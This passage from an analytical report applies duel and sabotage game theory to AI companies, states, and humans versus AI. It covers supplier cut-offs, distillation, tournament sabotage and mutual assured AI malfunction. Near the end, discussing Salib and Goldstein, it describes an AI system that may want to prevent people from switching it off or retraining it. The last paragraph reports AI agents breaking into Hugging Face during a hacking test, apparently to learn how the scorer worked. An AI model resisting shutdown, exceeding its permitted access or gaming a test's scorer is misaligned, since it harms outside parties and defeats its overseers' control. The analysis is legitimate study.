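On August 14, 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor. It proposed a shutoff date of November 12 and withheld future models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. After Musk bought Twitter, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now also part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

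The move could hardly have disabled Cursor. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts to the tool, and Cursor had 76 days to prepare. Here too, a bystander stood to gain from the fight. Anthropic promised the same day to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

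OpenAI may also have had a competitive motive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. But the contract gave OpenAI another reason to hurry. It could cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and it would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. A right that expires can push a suspicious company to act before it has evidence, much as a first-strike advantage does.

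OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended the deadline when November 12 arrived, and on December 2 the companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models will stay in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and that more developers will get access to Astra, OpenAI's flagship. The agreement also includes stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

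OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing, and that SpaceX wanted to protect an expensive purchase and perhaps win OpenAI as a data-centre customer.

OpenAI's August notice was partly a response to breaches by Musk's other companies, though not by Cursor, which OpenAI praised. It was also pre-emptive, because OpenAI feared what Cursor's new owner might do. It ended up working as a negotiating move, whether or not OpenAI intended it to. Unlike P's shot at Q, the notice could be withdrawn, and OpenAI had 76 days to do so.

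### Anthropic's cut-offs in 2025

Anthropic gave much less warning when it restricted Claude access for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025. AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts that this happened amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that the company had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power.

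Of the cut-offs described here, Anthropic's cut-off of Windsurf comes closest to pre-emption. Anthropic acted because it expected OpenAI to buy Windsurf, but OpenAI never completed the purchase. The cut-off did not eliminate Windsurf, which kept its other models and found a different buyer.

Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. AI Central attributes this to OpenAI's use of Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. Anthropic told Wired that it objected to OpenAI's technical staff using its coding tools, and that it would still allow benchmarking and safety tests. Either way, Anthropic was responding to what it considered a breach. AI Central writes that Anthropic was enforcing its ban on building competing systems in both cases. That explanation fits OpenAI better than Windsurf, which was not yet part of a competitor.

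Losing one of several AI models does fairly little harm to a coding tool. A company that reached most of its customers through a single app store would be at greater risk, especially if the store's owner sold a competing AI model. The owner could remove the company's app, which would be a noisy shot and might lead to a lawsuit, or move it slightly lower in the search results, which would be much closer to a silent shot.

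### Copying a rival's model

Musk's admission was about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to AI Central, he called the practice an industry standard. Distillation is usually silent, because the copier's requests can look like any other customer's.

Copying a rival's model is a poor way to eliminate the rival, which keeps its model and its customers and loses only part of its lead. Unlike the winner in a partial transfer, the copier takes nothing away from the victim. The copier's gain can therefore be much larger or much smaller than the victim's loss.

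A supplier's main response to copying is to cut off the customer's access. Suppose copying is worth 10 to the customer and continued access is worth 40. The threat deters copying if the customer expects to be caught at least 25% of the time. Better monitoring raises the chance of detection. Better models give the customer more to lose, but they are also more worth copying. If both values double, the threshold is still 25%.

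Timing matters more with scraped or licensed data, because a publisher can't take back text that a developer has already downloaded, whereas a landlord can take back a data centre. A developer that expects websites to block it therefore has a reason to copy them now, and a website owner who expects this has a reason to block it sooner. Both sides hurry because they fear what the other will do, as in a duel, although neither is trying to eliminate the other. The block also does the least harm to whichever developer copied the most before it.

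### Many small acts of sabotage

Rivals who cannot disable each other may still try to slow each other down. In Edward Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), workers compete for a prize such as a promotion and can improve their chances by working harder or by spoiling a colleague's work.

Suppose two equal workers compete for a winner's prize W, and the loser gets L. Each worker's measured output is their own effort, minus the colleague's sabotage, plus luck. Let g be how much one more unit of relative output raises the chance of winning. An extra unit of effort or sabotage is then worth g(W − L) to a worker. Each worker increases both until another unit of either would cost as much as it is worth, so a wider gap between the prizes increases both effort and sabotage.

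The gap had no effect in the basic timing duel, where firing took no effort, but it matters here because sabotage takes time and effort and is worthwhile only if the prize is large enough.

Lazear concluded that firms may do better with a narrower gap in pay, even though people then work less. In this report's own example, effort e costs e²/2 and sabotage s costs s². Let x be g(W − L), where W − L is the pay gap. Workers choose e = x and s = x/2. Output minus these costs is then x/2 − 3x²/4 per worker, which is highest when x is 1/3. If sabotage were impossible, the best x would be 1, so the possibility of sabotage makes the best pay gap a third as wide.

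Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch tested the theory in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), a laboratory experiment in which some participants acted as employers and set the pay, and others acted as workers and competed for it. Both effort and sabotage rose with the pay gap, as Lazear predicted. Participants sabotaged less when the instructions used the word "sabotage", and when employers and workers could talk and agree on flatter pay.

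This is better evidence for sharing the prize than any of the experiments on first strikes, because the size of the gap between the prizes was part of the test. However, it concerns harm that leaves the victim in the game, and the competitors were not companies with lawyers and customers. A narrower gap also reduces effort along with sabotage. In the case of AI developers, that may be welcome, because many people who propose sharing the prize want a slower race.

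### States that threaten to sabotage AI projects

Some strategists see sabotage as a way to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to stop it. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then escalate to attacks on power supplies or the data centres themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading states.

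Unlike nuclear deterrence, where a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, the threat here is to attack a rival that has built something but has not yet attacked anyone. Carrying out the threat is therefore a first strike, and the victim may retaliate, perhaps with ordinary weapons.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot reliably see how far their rivals have got, so they might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that the threat would be as clear or as certain as the nuclear one.

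Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state, a failed one 0 and restraint 50. The threat of sabotage then deters the state only if its rivals would notice and stop the bid at least half the time. If they notice 70% of bids and stop 70% of those, they stop only 49% of all bids, just below the threshold. Sabotage that only delays a project deters much less than sabotage that ends it, because if the state can try once more, its rivals have to stop each attempt about 71% of the time.

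Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparency, clear warnings about what would trigger an attack, and data centres far from cities. Transparency would reduce false alarms. But a threat of sabotage gives states a reason to hide their data centres or move them underground, and a rival that sees this has a reason to attack while it still can. The declining players in the preventive-war experiment were in the same position, since they had good odds only if they fought at once.

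### Trade between people and AI agents

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein apply similar reasoning to conflict between people and AI systems with different goals. They argue that the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma by default. People may want to switch off or retrain such a system, and the system may want to prevent that, so each side gains by disabling the other.

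Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems a right not to be harmed would change little. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, and a side that destroyed the other would lose all future trades with it.

Brams and Kilgour's models leave out trade of this kind. The author added it to the one-shot duel by supposing that a fraction w of the prize comes from trade and disappears if either player is eliminated. With equal shares and hit probability p for both players, attacking a peaceful rival is then worth

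p(1 − w) + 0.5(1 − p)².

When both players hit with probability 0.3, striking first yields no more than the 0.5 each expects from peace if trade makes up at least 15% of the prize. This threshold rises to 30% when they hit with probability 0.6 and to 50% when they never miss. Damage that occurs only in failed rounds could not deter players who hit more than half the time, but losing trade can, because the winner loses it too.

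Trade does less to prevent attacks motivated by fear. P's first-strike advantage is still p²(1 − w), so a player who is sure the other will attack does better by attacking first, unless the whole prize depends on trade.

The argument also requires each side to have something that the other wants and cannot simply take. If an AI system could do everything for itself more cheaply than people could, w might be very small. Someone must also enforce the rights. People could repeal them, and a system strong enough to defeat people could keep what it took regardless of what a court ruled. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore seems most useful while neither side can be confident of winning.

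AI agents have already carried out a coordinated attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to be interested mainly in how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face was not their rival for a prize, and METR's explanation does not suggest that they feared an attack from it. The break-in is therefore not evidence that greed or fear would lead agents to strike a rival first.
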